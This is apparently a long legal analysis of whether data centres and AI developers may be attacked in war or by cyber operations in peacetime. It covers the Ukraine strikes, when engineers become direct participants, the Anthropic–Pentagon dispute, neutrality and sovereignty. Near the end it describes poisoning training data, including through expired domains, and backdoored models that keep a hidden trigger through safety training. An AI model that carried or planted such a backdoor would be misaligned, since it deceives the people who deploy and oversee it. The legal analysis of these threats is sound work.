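In the law of war, a reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that one side commits to make the other stop its violations. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian objects, and it binds both Russia and Ukraine. Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres therefore cannot make a civilian data centre in Russia a lawful target, even if those attacks were unlawful. Iran has not joined the Protocol, and it is less settled whether customary law contains the same ban.

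According to an Associated Press report in the Star Tribune, the ICRC considers that the parts of an energy system that provide essential services to civilians are, in principle, civilian objects protected from both attack and reprisals. By the same reasoning, a data centre that runs hospital or banking services is protected unless it has become a military objective.

The ban on reprisals does not prohibit every attack that a government calls retaliation. If a data centre is helping the enemy's army to fight, a state may strike it under the ordinary rules, even if anger over an earlier attack influenced the timing. Ukraine's wish to retaliate explains why it chose October, but is not evidence of what Yandex's servers were doing for the Russian army.

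### Military use without published evidence

Milanovic and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, examined both sides' justifications in the Ukraine war. According to ANNA News' *ВСУ нарушают международное право ударами по дата-центрам России* (2026), they concluded that Ukraine's strikes may conflict with IHL because Ukraine had not shown that the sites had a military use. ANNA News is a pro-Russian outlet, and its headline presents this qualified conclusion as a definite violation. Russia's claims about the data centres in Kyiv also need evidence of military use.

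Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at RUSI, went further and told Politico that the strikes on Russian data centres probably violated IHL. The public record supports the more cautious wording. IHL does not generally require an attacker to publish its evidence, which could expose its spies, so Ukraine's silence does not show that it lacked evidence. Klonowska and Schmitt were similarly cautious about Iran, and said a definitive judgement was impossible without knowing who had used Amazon's sites.

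Secrecy has a drawback for the attacker, though, because other governments cannot tell whether it has secret evidence or none. Each unexplained strike also makes it easier for the next attacker to claim that its target had a military use. A state could reduce the problem by saying what kind of military work a site did, without revealing how it knew.

The strikes also have defenders. O'Brien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, argues that the Yandex attacks almost certainly show what people will consider an effective and legitimate strategic target from now on. This is mainly a prediction about strategy. An attack can be effective because it damages a country's economy, but the majority view is that economic damage is not a military advantage. According to UA.News' *The NYT reported on a new front in the economic war*, The New York Times described the data-centre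 strikes in economic terms.

Euromaidan Press' *Russia and Ukraine justify their strikes the same way* (2026) offers a more legal defence. It argues that although both governments call their targets military, the facts support only Ukraine's claim. But the article dates from August and concerns power grids, ports and warehouses. Its method of checking each claim against the facts is right for data centres too, but the facts needed to judge the Sasovo case are not public.

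President Volodymyr Zelensky said the strikes had helped make social media less toxic, after posts reported a fall in activity by pro-Russian bots. Independent researchers found no direct evidence that the strikes had disrupted Russian disinformation campaigns, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Je to ještě legitimní cíl?*. Even if the strikes had done so, hosting propaganda would not alone have made the data centres lawful targets.

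A court might not need to decide what each data centre was being used for. In 2024, judges of the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for the Russian officials Sergei Shoigu and Valery Gerasimov over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity system. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes targeted civilian objects and that, for any installations that might have been military objectives, the expected civilian harm was excessive. Prosecutors could make the same arguments about data centres, but excessive harm would be harder to prove if most of it was loss of service.

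### Cyber operations in the same wars

Russia and Ukraine had long carried out cyberattacks against each other, and retaliation against digital infrastructure was an established pattern in the war before they used drones against data centres. Georgia Tech notes that in 2024 Ukrainian hackers destroyed data in a data centre affiliated with the Russian military. War on the Rocks describes what appears to be the same operation as a response to Russian cyberattacks, especially the hacking of Kyivstar.

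A drone strike that sets a data centre on fire is plainly an attack, but whether wiping its disks is also an attack depends on the unsettled questions about data and loss of functionality.

A wipe also leaves the machines in place. A company with backups can reload its data, whereas Yandex may need years to replace damaged A100 chips. A drone strike therefore does more lasting damage if the attacker wants to slow AI development. If the aim is to interrupt a particular military system, a cyber operation may, if feasible, achieve as much with less harm to civilians. The 2024 operation shows that Ukrainian hackers could wipe one Russian provider's data, but not that they had access to Yandex's network in October 2026.

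Cyber operations can also cause widespread harm. In February 2022, hackers disabled part of the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's armed forces used. According to a legal commentary on the Lieber Institute's website, which sets out a view from Ukraine's defence ministry, it is doubtful that the operation gained any concrete military advantage. Ukrainian officials said it had "no tactical impact" because the army had prepared other connections. The commentary also describes extensive civilian damage.

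Ukraine's argument about Viasat also applies to both sides' strikes on data centres. DIESL reports that Ukraine moved critical government and banking work abroad in 2022, while sanctions and Russia's own policies concentrated Russia's critical work at home. If Ukraine's army did the same as its government and banks, Russia gained little militarily by bombing data centres in Kyiv. Ukraine might gain more from striking Russian data centres, but only if the Russian army depended on them.

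### What the strikes show about customary law

Customary law depends on what states do and on what they accept as law. The governments' explanations suggest that no new rule is emerging under which commercial data centres are ordinary targets, although the number of strikes might suggest one. Russia claimed that its targets served Ukraine's army, and by July Iran was claiming that Amazon served American military intelligence. Neither government would need such claims if it thought it could lawfully bomb any data centre.

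The International Court of Justice explained in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that when a state breaks a rule but defends itself by relying on exceptions or justifications within that rule, its defence confirms the rule. On this reasoning, even a false claim of military use supports the protection of civilian data centres, because by making it the attacker accepts that it needs a military reason.

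Ukraine's position is less consistent. In September, Sybiha called data centres crucial civilian infrastructure, but in October Ukraine bombed Russian data centres and spoke of retaliation. The statement and the bombing are compatible only if the Russian sites had a military role that the Ukrainian ones lacked. Ukraine did not claim a right to attack civilian objects, so the bombing is stronger evidence that it may have broken an existing rule than that a new one is emerging.

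The strikes provide little evidence about the disputed parts of the law. They involved only a few states, and the main legal disagreements about computers concern operations that cause no physical damage. Drone strikes cannot show whether governments regard deleting a model's weights as an attack. They also do not settle how much proof of military use an attacker needs. If other governments accept unsupported claims of military use, the rule could remain formally in force but protect very few data centres.

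## What private ownership changes for the company, its staff and its home state

Private ownership does not change a data centre's protection in war. The data centre is civilian until it meets the test for a military objective. The company's employees are also civilians, unless they belong to the armed forces, and they keep their protection until they take a direct part in the fighting.

A building and the people inside it can have different legal status. If an army runs its targeting software in a data centre, the enemy may be entitled to bomb the building, but the technicians remain civilians, and the enemy is not allowed to attack them at home.

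Private ownership matters more for other questions, such as whether the company can limit what an army does with its machines, who can complain about an attack, and who pays for the damage.

### When an employee becomes a lawful target

Civilians lose their protection "for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities, a phrase that no treaty defines. Greipl, D’Cunha and colleagues (2025), in *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations*, a report by the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, apply a test that the ICRC published in 2009. An act must meet all three of its conditions:

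- **Threshold of harm.** The act is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
- **Direct causation.** The act leads directly to that harm, or is an integral part of a coordinated military operation that does.
- **Belligerent nexus.** The act is designed to cause the harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other.

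The Tallinn experts generally accepted these conditions, although states and scholars still disagree about some details. The ICRC's 2009 guidance illustrates direct causation with ammunition deliveries. A driver who takes shells to a firing position at the front participates directly, but neither a driver who takes them from the factory to a port nor the workers who make them do. Greipl and colleagues reason that employees who develop and sell malware are not direct participants either.

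| Employee | Harm to the enemy | Direct causation | Designed to help one side | Direct participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher training a general model | None expected | No | No | No |
| Engineer maintaining a cloud region that an army also uses | Possible, by keeping the army's systems running | No, if it is routine upkeep | No, because it serves every customer | No |
| Engineer tuning a targeting model for a current operation | Likely | Yes, if the work is an integral part of that operation | Yes | Probably |
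| Security engineer defending the network | Only if it frustrates an enemy military operation | Depends on the system | Depends on what the engineer knows and intends | No for civilian systems, possibly for military ones |

A researcher who works on an AI model stays protected even if an army later adopts it. A cloud engineer could lose protection by helping an army restore a failed targeting system during a battle, because that would be closer to delivering shells to the front.

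Tuning a targeting model is the most dangerous of the four jobs. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) warns that an aggressive adversary could classify anyone who refines such models as a direct participant. That argument goes too far if it is applied to all such work. An engineer who improves the accuracy of next year's version is doing something similar to weapons production, but one who trains the model to recognise the vehicles of a brigade that the army will attack the next morning is contributing to a specific operation. That engineer still regains protection once the participation ends, although lawyers disagree about when that happens if an operation takes effect later.

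A security engineer's protection depends mostly on which system is under attack. Greipl and colleagues say that sharing threat information to defend civilian objects is not direct participation, but that sharing it to defend a military objective might be. On the example campus, one security team may guard both the public's machines and the army's. The team may not know whether an intruder is a criminal gang or State C, which makes it doubtful that its members are acting for one side in the war, and when there is doubt, C must presume that they are protected. An engineer who stops C from stealing the weights of the public model is defending a civilian system and remains protected even if C is known to be responsible.

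IHL does not forbid adult civilians from taking part in hostilities, but unlike soldiers, they can be prosecuted for it. If C captured the engineer who tuned the targeting model, it could prosecute that person under its own criminal law.

Greipl and colleagues advise governments to avoid involving civilians in work close to the fighting where possible, and otherwise to enlist them or at least warn them of the risks. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives, from companies including Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, as reserve officers. Enlisting gives employees a soldier's immunity from prosecution for lawful acts of war, but the enemy may then lawfully attack them at any time while they are on active duty.

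### How far companies control military use

In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract worth up to $9 billion. The four compete for individual orders, which can include work at every classification level. They provide the computers and services, and military users decide what to run on them.

A cloud provider can still cut off a customer's services. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in Europe. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, without reading the customer's files, and found evidence that supported parts of the report. In September it disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services it supplied to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

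The case shows how limited this control is. Microsoft acted only after journalists had investigated, and according to the Guardian the unit had already moved the data elsewhere. Withdrawing the services may have made Microsoft's data centres less likely targets, but it probably shifted the risk to those of another provider.

A developer has less control over how its model is used when the model runs on someone else's computers. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's terms prohibited using the model for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes these terms as a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not technically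 enforce them or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. It was putting similar pressure on four leading AI developers, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and AI surveillance, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for the first and that existing law had not anticipated the second.

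On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

The courts have since reached different results on the two designations. On 27 August the California court struck down one, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, even though it could not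 alter the model after deployment. The majority did not require malicious intent. The dissenting judge would have, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to rehear it because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The request was still pending in late November, and the designation, which the appeals court had upheld, remained in force.

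The main argument for the Pentagon is that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how to fight a war. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. The California court did not dispute that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, but it objected to the wider penalties, which included barring defence contractors from any business with Anthropic.

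The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic Pentagon breakdown* reports that OpenAI, by contrast, accepted use of its models for "all lawful purposes" but negotiated the right to build in its own technical safeguards. It also supplies its models only through the cloud, and argues that this rules out autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board. Anthropic had considered the same solution and judged it inadequate.

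These disputes matter less for the law of targeting than for the companies' relations with their government. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed its model to be used for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. Either use could make a data centre running the model a military objective, even if the contract prohibited autonomous weapons. An enemy also usually cannot read the contract. A company that wants its sites to remain civilian would have to refuse far more military work than Anthropic did, or keep that work at separate sites.

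### Who can complain about an attack

A company cannot bring a claim against a state at the International Court of Justice, which hears only disputes between states. It can try to sue in its own country's courts, but foreign states are generally immune there for the acts of their armed forces. In 2012, the International Court upheld that immunity even for German war crimes in the Second World War.

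The state where the data centre stands can complain in its own right, but the company's home state can complain only on the company's behalf. It does so through diplomatic protection, in which a state takes up an injury to one of its nationals as its own claim.

The leading case on which state can bring a claim for harm to a company is *Barcelona Traction* (1970). The company supplied electricity in Spain, was incorporated in Canada and belonged mostly to Belgian shareholders. After Spanish courts declared it bankrupt, Belgium brought a claim for the shareholders. The International Court of Justice rejected it because the alleged wrong was to the company, and only Canada could claim for that. Canada had stopped pursuing the matter years earlier, so the shareholders received nothing.

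An AI developer's investors are in the same position. If the developer is incorporated in one country and most of its investment comes from another, the investors' government generally cannot claim if the developer's data centre is destroyed. Claims can also be divided between states. SMEX points out that many data centre operators in the Gulf rent space and power to companies that bring their own servers, so after a strike one state might have a claim for the building and another for the servers.

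Diplomatic protection is also unreliable. The home state can refuse to act, settle for less than the loss or drop the claim to improve relations with the attacker. International law does not clearly require it to pass on any compensation to the company. Normally the company must first try the courts of the state that harmed it, but the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, makes an exception if the victim had no relevant connection with that state. A developer could rely on that exception if a foreign army hacked its computers from abroad.

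### Who pays for the damage

An attack on a foreign-owned data centre would closely resemble the US Navy's cutting of telegraph cables off Cuba in 1898, during the Spanish-American War. The Navy wanted to disrupt Spain's military communications, but the cables belonged to a British company, the Cuba Submarine Telegraph Company. Britain sought compensation on the company's behalf, and a tribunal rejected the claim in 1923. According to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026), the tribunal held that a state need not compensate private owners for legitimate acts of war. The company's contracts with Spain also required it to carry official messages, which tied its business to the Spanish war effort.

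Abuwasel concludes that companies are very unlikely to recover their losses from the states that attacked data centres in 2026. That is a fair prediction, but the award does not settle every case, because it concerned a lawful act of war. A state that unlawfully attacks a civilian data centre owes reparation, though the problem is usually getting it to pay.

The main modern exception followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The UN Security Council set up a commission that used money from Iraq's oil exports to pay out $52.4 billion for losses, including those of businesses. Iraq was liable because the invasion itself was unlawful, so a business did not have to prove that a particular bombing had violated IHL. But the system depended on Iraq's defeat and on none of the Council's permanent members vetoing it.

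Ordinary property and business interruption insurance often excludes losses from war, but how far such exclusions apply to cyber operations has been disputed. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Western governments attributed to Russia's military, caused the drug company Merck about $1.4 billion in losses. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that Merck's insurers could not rely on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action", because the wording did not cover a cyberattack on a company outside any military action.

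From March 2023, the Lloyd's of London market required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude losses from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function. The theft or deletion of one developer's model weights would probably not have that effect, so a policy might still pay if it covered their value.

The company may also owe money to its customers. Contracts often excuse failures caused by extraordinary events, but Abuwasel cites 2017 Dubai judgments that held an airline operator liable for a charter flight cancelled when the war in Yemen closed Saudi airspace. The courts reasoned that the operator had signed the contract during a regional war and should have foreseen the disruption. Cloud providers that now sign contracts in the Gulf without mentioning war could be held liable for the same reason.

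A company may also be able to claim under an investment treaty, although the claim is against the country that hosts the data centre, not the attacker. Many treaties allow a foreign company to take its host government to arbitration without help from its home state. They commonly promise "full protection and security", which requires the host to take reasonable care to protect the investment. In *AAPL v. Sri Lanka* (1990), government forces destroyed a shrimp farm during an operation against rebels. The tribunal awarded the foreign investor $460,000 because Sri Lanka had not taken reasonable precautions first, such as asking the company to remove suspected staff.

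A host government does not have to guarantee that it will stop every missile. A company's claim against the government would be more likely to succeed if the government had ignored a specific warning or seized the company's machines for its own army. Hickey and colleagues caution that many treaties exempt measures taken for essential security, which could defeat a claim during a war.

### What a neutral host must do

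Microsoft once urged technology companies to act as a neutral "Digital Switzerland", but the duties of neutrality in war fall mainly on states. Hague Convention V of 1907 makes neutral territory inviolable and forbids warring states to use it for certain military purposes. The neutral state must not allow such use, but it does not have to stop private companies from exporting weapons or warring states from using telegraph and telephone cables. If it restricts either, it must treat both sides alike.

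The 1907 rules are hard to apply to AI computing. A cloud region that carries an army's emails resembles a telegraph cable, so a neutral state could allow it. But under Rule 152 of the Tallinn Manual, a neutral state must not knowingly let a warring state carry out belligerent operations, such as launching malware against its enemy, from computers on the neutral state's territory. Running a model that finds targets for drones based elsewhere falls between these cases.

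The 1907 Convention prohibits a warring state from setting up its own military radio station on neutral territory, or from using one built before the war for purely military purposes and not open to the public. By analogy, a cluster reserved for a foreign army is harder to reconcile with neutrality than a public cloud region that the army uses like any other customer. This conflicts with the law of targeting, which encourages states to separate military work from civilian work. A neutral state that provides separate machines for a foreign army's targeting makes its civilians safer but weakens its claim to be neutral. It could avoid the conflict by refusing to host that work.

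If a neutral state does not end a violation, Rule 153 allows the injured side to take the necessary steps to stop it. The commentary limits this to serious violations that pose an immediate threat, when there is no feasible and timely alternative. Any attack must also comply with the UN Charter. Greipl and colleagues stress that the Charter's strict limits on force apply to an attack on an object outside the warring states even if the object has lost its protection under IHL.

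### States A and B and the example campus

Suppose State B, which hosts the campus, is at war with State C, while State A, where the company is incorporated, is at peace. B's army runs its targeting software on 3,000 accelerators in the second building, and C bombs that building.

State A can take up the company's claim, as Britain did for the cable company. If the building C attacked was a military objective and the harm to civilians was not excessive, A will probably lose for the same reason Britain did. If C also destroyed the training building, which did no military work, A would have a much stronger claim. The 70,000 accelerators there were worth $2.1 billion, at $30,000 each. B could also complain about the attack on its territory, but any settlement it reached with C might leave the company with nothing.

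If A and B have an investment treaty, the company could accuse B of failing to protect the campus. B would answer that the company accepted the risk by choosing to rent machines to B's army. That answer would fail if B had requisitioned the machines.

State A would not breach its neutrality just because a company incorporated there served State B's army from a campus in B. It could do so if its government supplied the computing itself, because the freedom to trade with a warring state belongs to private companies. Some governments argue that a state may help the victim of aggression without joining the war, but others do not accept that exception.

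Now suppose A and C are at war, B has stayed out of it, and A's army is using the 3,000 accelerators to find targets. C could call on B to stop the targeting work, and B could order the company to move it to A. If B did nothing, C might be entitled to disable the army's account, provided the threat was serious and immediate.

Bombing the campus would be much harder to justify. Even if the second building qualified as a military objective, C would be using force against a state it was not at war with, and would need a justification under the Charter, such as self-defence. Without one, B would have a claim against C however carefully C had chosen its target.

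## The law on cyber operations against AI developers in peacetime

Most hostile operations against AI developers happen when the states involved are at peace, so the rules on lawful targets and proportionality do not apply. Three rules of general international law could still forbid such an operation, in order of severity: the ban on the use of force, the ban on coercive intervention, and the duty to respect other states' sovereignty. All three bind only states, so they cover a hacking group's actions only if a state is responsible for them.

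Suppose State C is at peace with State B, where the example campus is located. C's hackers could copy the current model's weights, poison the training data for the next model, halt the training cluster with a software command, or disable the cooling so that accelerators burn out.

### The use of force

Governments decide whether a cyber operation breaks the UN Charter's ban on the use of force mainly by looking at its effects. In statements the United Nations published in 2021, the United Kingdom asks whether the effects resemble those of conventional weapons. The United States looks for death, injury or "significant destruction", and would treat any operation that causes the kind of damage a bomb or missile does as a use of force.

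Burning out accelerators could meet both tests. If the cooling failure ruined 5,000 of them at $30,000 each, the company would lose $150 million of equipment, as it might in a missile strike. The closest precedent is Stuxnet, malware that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site around 2010. Law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen write in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* that many people consider Stuxnet a use of force, but that no state has formally said so.

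Copying a commercial model's weights destroys nothing and falls well below the threshold for a use of force. Halting a training cluster probably does too. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, a July 2026 article about a survey of the allies' legal positions, reports that Austria and France accept that an operation without physical damage might be a use of force, and that many NATO governments would take severe economic harm into account. But a week of lost training at one company is a small loss for a national economy.

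Corn and Jensen think data poisoning is also unlikely to be a use of force. France might disagree if the model was for its army. Its 2019 statement, which CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)* reproduces, mentions penetrating military systems to compromise French defence capabilities as something that could qualify. (CCDCOE is a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia.)

Most NATO members also distinguish a use of force from an "armed attack", the graver category that entitles a state to use force in self-defence, but the United States does not. If C burned out the accelerators in an American data centre, the United States could therefore claim a right to respond with force, within the limits of necessity and proportionality. France might consider the same damage unlawful but too limited to justify a military response.

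### Coercive intervention

The International Court of Justice set out two elements of unlawful intervention in its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment. A state must use coercion, and the coercion must concern a matter that each state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy. The United States describes this as a relatively narrow rule.

Theft of weights does not meet the first element, coercion, because B's government can make all the same choices as before. Disabling the cluster could be coercive, depending on what C wants. If C shuts it down and threatens to do so again unless B lifts its chip export restrictions, C is trying to change B's policy. If C only wants its own developers to catch up, it harms a company in B without demanding anything of B's government.

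Some governments define intervention more broadly. The African Union's statement, in CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*, covers policies designed to restrain another state's will, even if the policies fail or leave that state some freedom of choice. France's statement goes further. It lists interference that harms France's economic system as a possible violation, and that sentence does not mention coercion.

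Poisoning is harder to classify. Kurosaki (2026) argues in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that secretly manipulating training data does not deprive a state of its freedom to choose its policies. But secrecy cannot be the deciding factor, because the United States regards manipulating another country's election results as a clear violation, and a state can do that secretly too. A better test is whether the manipulation takes over a decision that belongs to the state. Poisoning a model that B's health ministry uses to allocate scarce medicines might meet this test, while poisoning a general chatbot would not. The United Kingdom already lists targeting essential medical services as a possible intervention.

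Corn and Jensen similarly focus on the intended outcome, and consider data corruption coercive if the intruder means to dictate the other state's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative. Whether the data is public or private does not affect whether the operation is coercive, but it may affect the second element, because governments do not normally decide a company's training plans.

That may change as governments build AI programmes of their own. Kurosaki cites an index that had counted, by January 2026, nearly 130 national initiatives in more than 50 countries aimed at AI free of foreign control. If the example campus belonged to such a programme, and C disabled the campus to make B keep buying C's models, B would have a good argument that both elements were present.

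### Three positions on sovereignty

Sovereignty gives a state exclusive authority over its territory, including the computers there. An operation can breach sovereignty without force or coercion, so this rule could cover operations that the prohibitions on force and intervention do not. Kurosaki divides governments into three camps on sovereignty, but some governments' own texts do not fit neatly into any one camp.

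| Position | Who holds it | Who is close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access by a state is a violation | France, African Union | Austria, Iran |
| The operation must cause damage or loss of function, or interfere with government functions | Most Tallinn Manual experts, Germany, Netherlands | Japan |
| No commitment to a separate rule on sovereignty | United Kingdom, United States | |

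France treats any "cyberattack" on its digital systems as a breach. Opinio Juris' *France’s Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (2019) explains that France uses the word for any operation that compromises a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, so entering the system is enough. The African Union, which has 55 members, calls any unauthorised access by a state to infrastructure on another state's territory unlawful, and expressly rejects a minimum level of harm. It argues that a threshold would in practice favour the most powerful states, because technical abilities are so unequal.

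Austria is less categorical than Kurosaki's grouping suggests. CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)* says that industrial cyber espionage against corporations "may also violate" sovereignty. In its example, spies enter a foreign ministry's network and the ministry has to shut down the whole system, so the operation causes a loss of function as well as an intrusion. According to a commentary in Just Security, it is unclear whether Austria would object to every harmless intrusion. Iran, which CCDCOE places near France, also says only that unlawful intrusion may be a breach.

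The Tallinn experts accepted that physical damage violates sovereignty and that loss of function sometimes does, but they could not agree on how serious the loss must be. They also considered it a violation to interfere with "inherently governmental functions", such as collecting taxes or holding elections. Germany and the Netherlands have endorsed this approach, according to CCDCOE.

Japan's position is looser. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Basic Position of the Government of Japan* (2021) says that causing damage or loss of function in critical infrastructure may violate sovereignty. It does not say that lesser intrusions are lawful.

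The United Kingdom denies that sovereignty by itself provides a clear basis for any prohibition beyond non-intervention. The United States, by contrast, says that remote operations on another state's computers are not automatically unlawful, but that some could be even if they involve neither force nor intervention, without specifying which. Terry (2024) notes in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* that the Obama administration regarded violations of sovereignty as unlawful, so American policy has become less definite.

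### What each rule forbids on the example campus

| Operation by State C | Use of force | Coercive intervention | Sovereignty, if access is enough | Sovereignty, if harm is required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | No | No | Violation | Probably not a violation |
| Poison data inside the company's network | Very unlikely | Only if C is trying to control a choice that belongs to B | Violation | Disputed, at least until the model fails |
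| Plant bad data on public websites | Very unlikely | As above | Probably not, except perhaps under France's text | Disputed, at least until the model fails |
| Halt the cluster for a week | Unlikely | Only if C is pressing B to change its policy | Violation | Probably a violation |
| Burn out accelerators | Probably, if the destruction is significant | As above | Violation | Violation |

A harm-based rule is least useful against poisoning. A poisoned model may behave normally until it meets a particular trigger, and Kurosaki notes that the hidden behaviour can survive standard safety training. B could argue that the model was defective from the start, but might be unable to prove it for months or years. Under an access-based rule, B would only have to show that C entered the network.

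Even the stricter rule has a gap, because an attacker can tamper with training data without unauthorised access to a developer's network. Kurosaki cites research showing that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets behind major AI models for as little as $60, by buying expired web addresses that the datasets still pointed to. France might still object to such an attack, because its text also covers effects produced on its territory by digital means.

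Sovereignty also protects the state where the computers are located, which may not be the state with the greatest interest in them. If State C copies the weights from the campus in State B, it enters B's territory, but nothing happens on the territory of State A, where the company is incorporated. A may have no sovereignty claim of its own, even if it has export controls on the weights. The African Union's text recognizes that an operation can violate a third state's sovereignty, but only if it has effects there, such as a loss of function.

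Although military use can make the campus a target in war, it can strengthen the campus's protection in peacetime. If the 3,000 military accelerators run workloads for B's army, disabling them may interfere with national defence, which the Tallinn experts regarded as an inherently governmental function. B could then complain even if the shutdown was too brief to count as a loss of function.

### Espionage and sabotage

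The traditional view is that international law does not prohibit espionage as such. The Tallinn experts agreed, but added that a spying operation is unlawful if any aspect of it is unlawful, a qualification quoted by interface, a European technology policy institute. So if unauthorised access violates sovereignty, stealing model weights through such access does too.

Terry argues that a state violates another state's sovereignty when it enters a server there from abroad to spy. A foreign aircraft that crosses a border without consent violates sovereignty even if it damages nothing, and the United States said so in 2023 when a Chinese surveillance balloon flew over its territory. Terry sees no reason for a different rule for servers. The spying takes place where the server is located, and the local authorities would often need a court order to obtain the same data.

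The comparison with aircraft is the weak point, because an aircraft is physically inside the country, while a hacker's commands travel over a network that constantly carries foreign signals. The United States relied on this difference in its 2021 statement, noting that the internet's design may lead to some encroachment on other jurisdictions. That is a good reason not to treat every foreign signal as a violation, but it is less convincing when someone copies two terabytes of weights that the owner locked away, since such copying is not a side effect of how the internet works.

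Corn and Jensen reach the opposite conclusion from Terry, even though the operation they consider is more harmful. They ask whether the United States could lawfully poison or corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI. They find no rule against cyber sabotage as such, just as there is none against espionage. An operation could amount to coercive intervention, depending on factors such as the data's source and its value to AI development. But they conclude that a carefully designed operation could impede China's progress without breaking international law. They do not advocate such operations, but some strategists want to keep the option of sabotaging a rival's AI project as a deterrent.

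Peacetime sabotage by states is not new. In 1916, before the United States entered the First World War, German agents blew up two million tons of war materials in New York harbour. According to one account, the United States supplied the Soviet Union with doctored software in the early 1980s, which eventually led to a major pipeline disaster. These cases do not show that states regarded sabotage as lawful. The sabotage was secret, and neither government defended it as a legal right at the time.

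The larger problem is that Corn and Jensen test the operation against the bans on force and intervention but not against a separate rule on sovereignty. Their conclusion fits the British position and might fit the American one. Under the African Union's position, entering a Chinese developer's network to corrupt its data would be unlawful however carefully the intruder designed the operation. By the same reasoning Corn and Jensen use, if the United States may quietly corrupt a Chinese training run, China may do the same to an American one.

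### What states lose by protecting their own spying

Kurosaki's argument centres on the problem that a strict rule on sovereignty protects a state from foreign hackers but also restricts its own. The United States and the United Kingdom have large intelligence agencies, and have preferred to leave them free to enter foreign networks as long as they cause no damage. This made sense when the two states expected to gain more from such intrusions than they lost. Now they want to protect AI models, which an adversary can steal through the same kind of intrusion they have declined to call unlawful.

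If the theft does not violate international law, the victim state cannot take countermeasures. It can still impose sanctions or indict the hackers, as the United States has done for a decade. But Kurosaki points out that these steps come after the loss, and that allies imposing sanctions under their own laws have not jointly found that anyone broke international law.

Kurosaki cites an American export control as part of the evidence that these governments now value AI assets differently. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created the first control on the weights of advanced models, with a presumption that the government would refuse licences for most destinations. The government said the control was necessary to protect national security. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, so the rule is weak evidence of current policy.

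Better evidence comes from June 2026, when the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. According to The National (2026), Anthropic said the department was worried that someone could compromise the models and that the wrong people might obtain them.

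Kurosaki also relies on Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains that began in December 2025 and had 24 signatories by July 2026, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia. Kurosaki describes its declaration as a commitment to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control", but the text is weaker. In the version reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, the signatories "understand the importance" of coordinating the enforcement of their own policies for that purpose. A copy on the Lithuanian government's website refers to cooperation on enforcement instead. Neither passage states that undue access violates international law.

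All this evidence supports the first half of the argument, that the United States considers advanced models important to its security. It is weaker support for the second half, that the United States considers stealing or poisoning AI assets wrongful. Kurosaki treats the export controls and the declaration as implicit claims to that effect. But a government can restrict what companies send abroad without taking any view on what foreign spies may do, just as states have long kept secrets while accepting that others would try to steal them.

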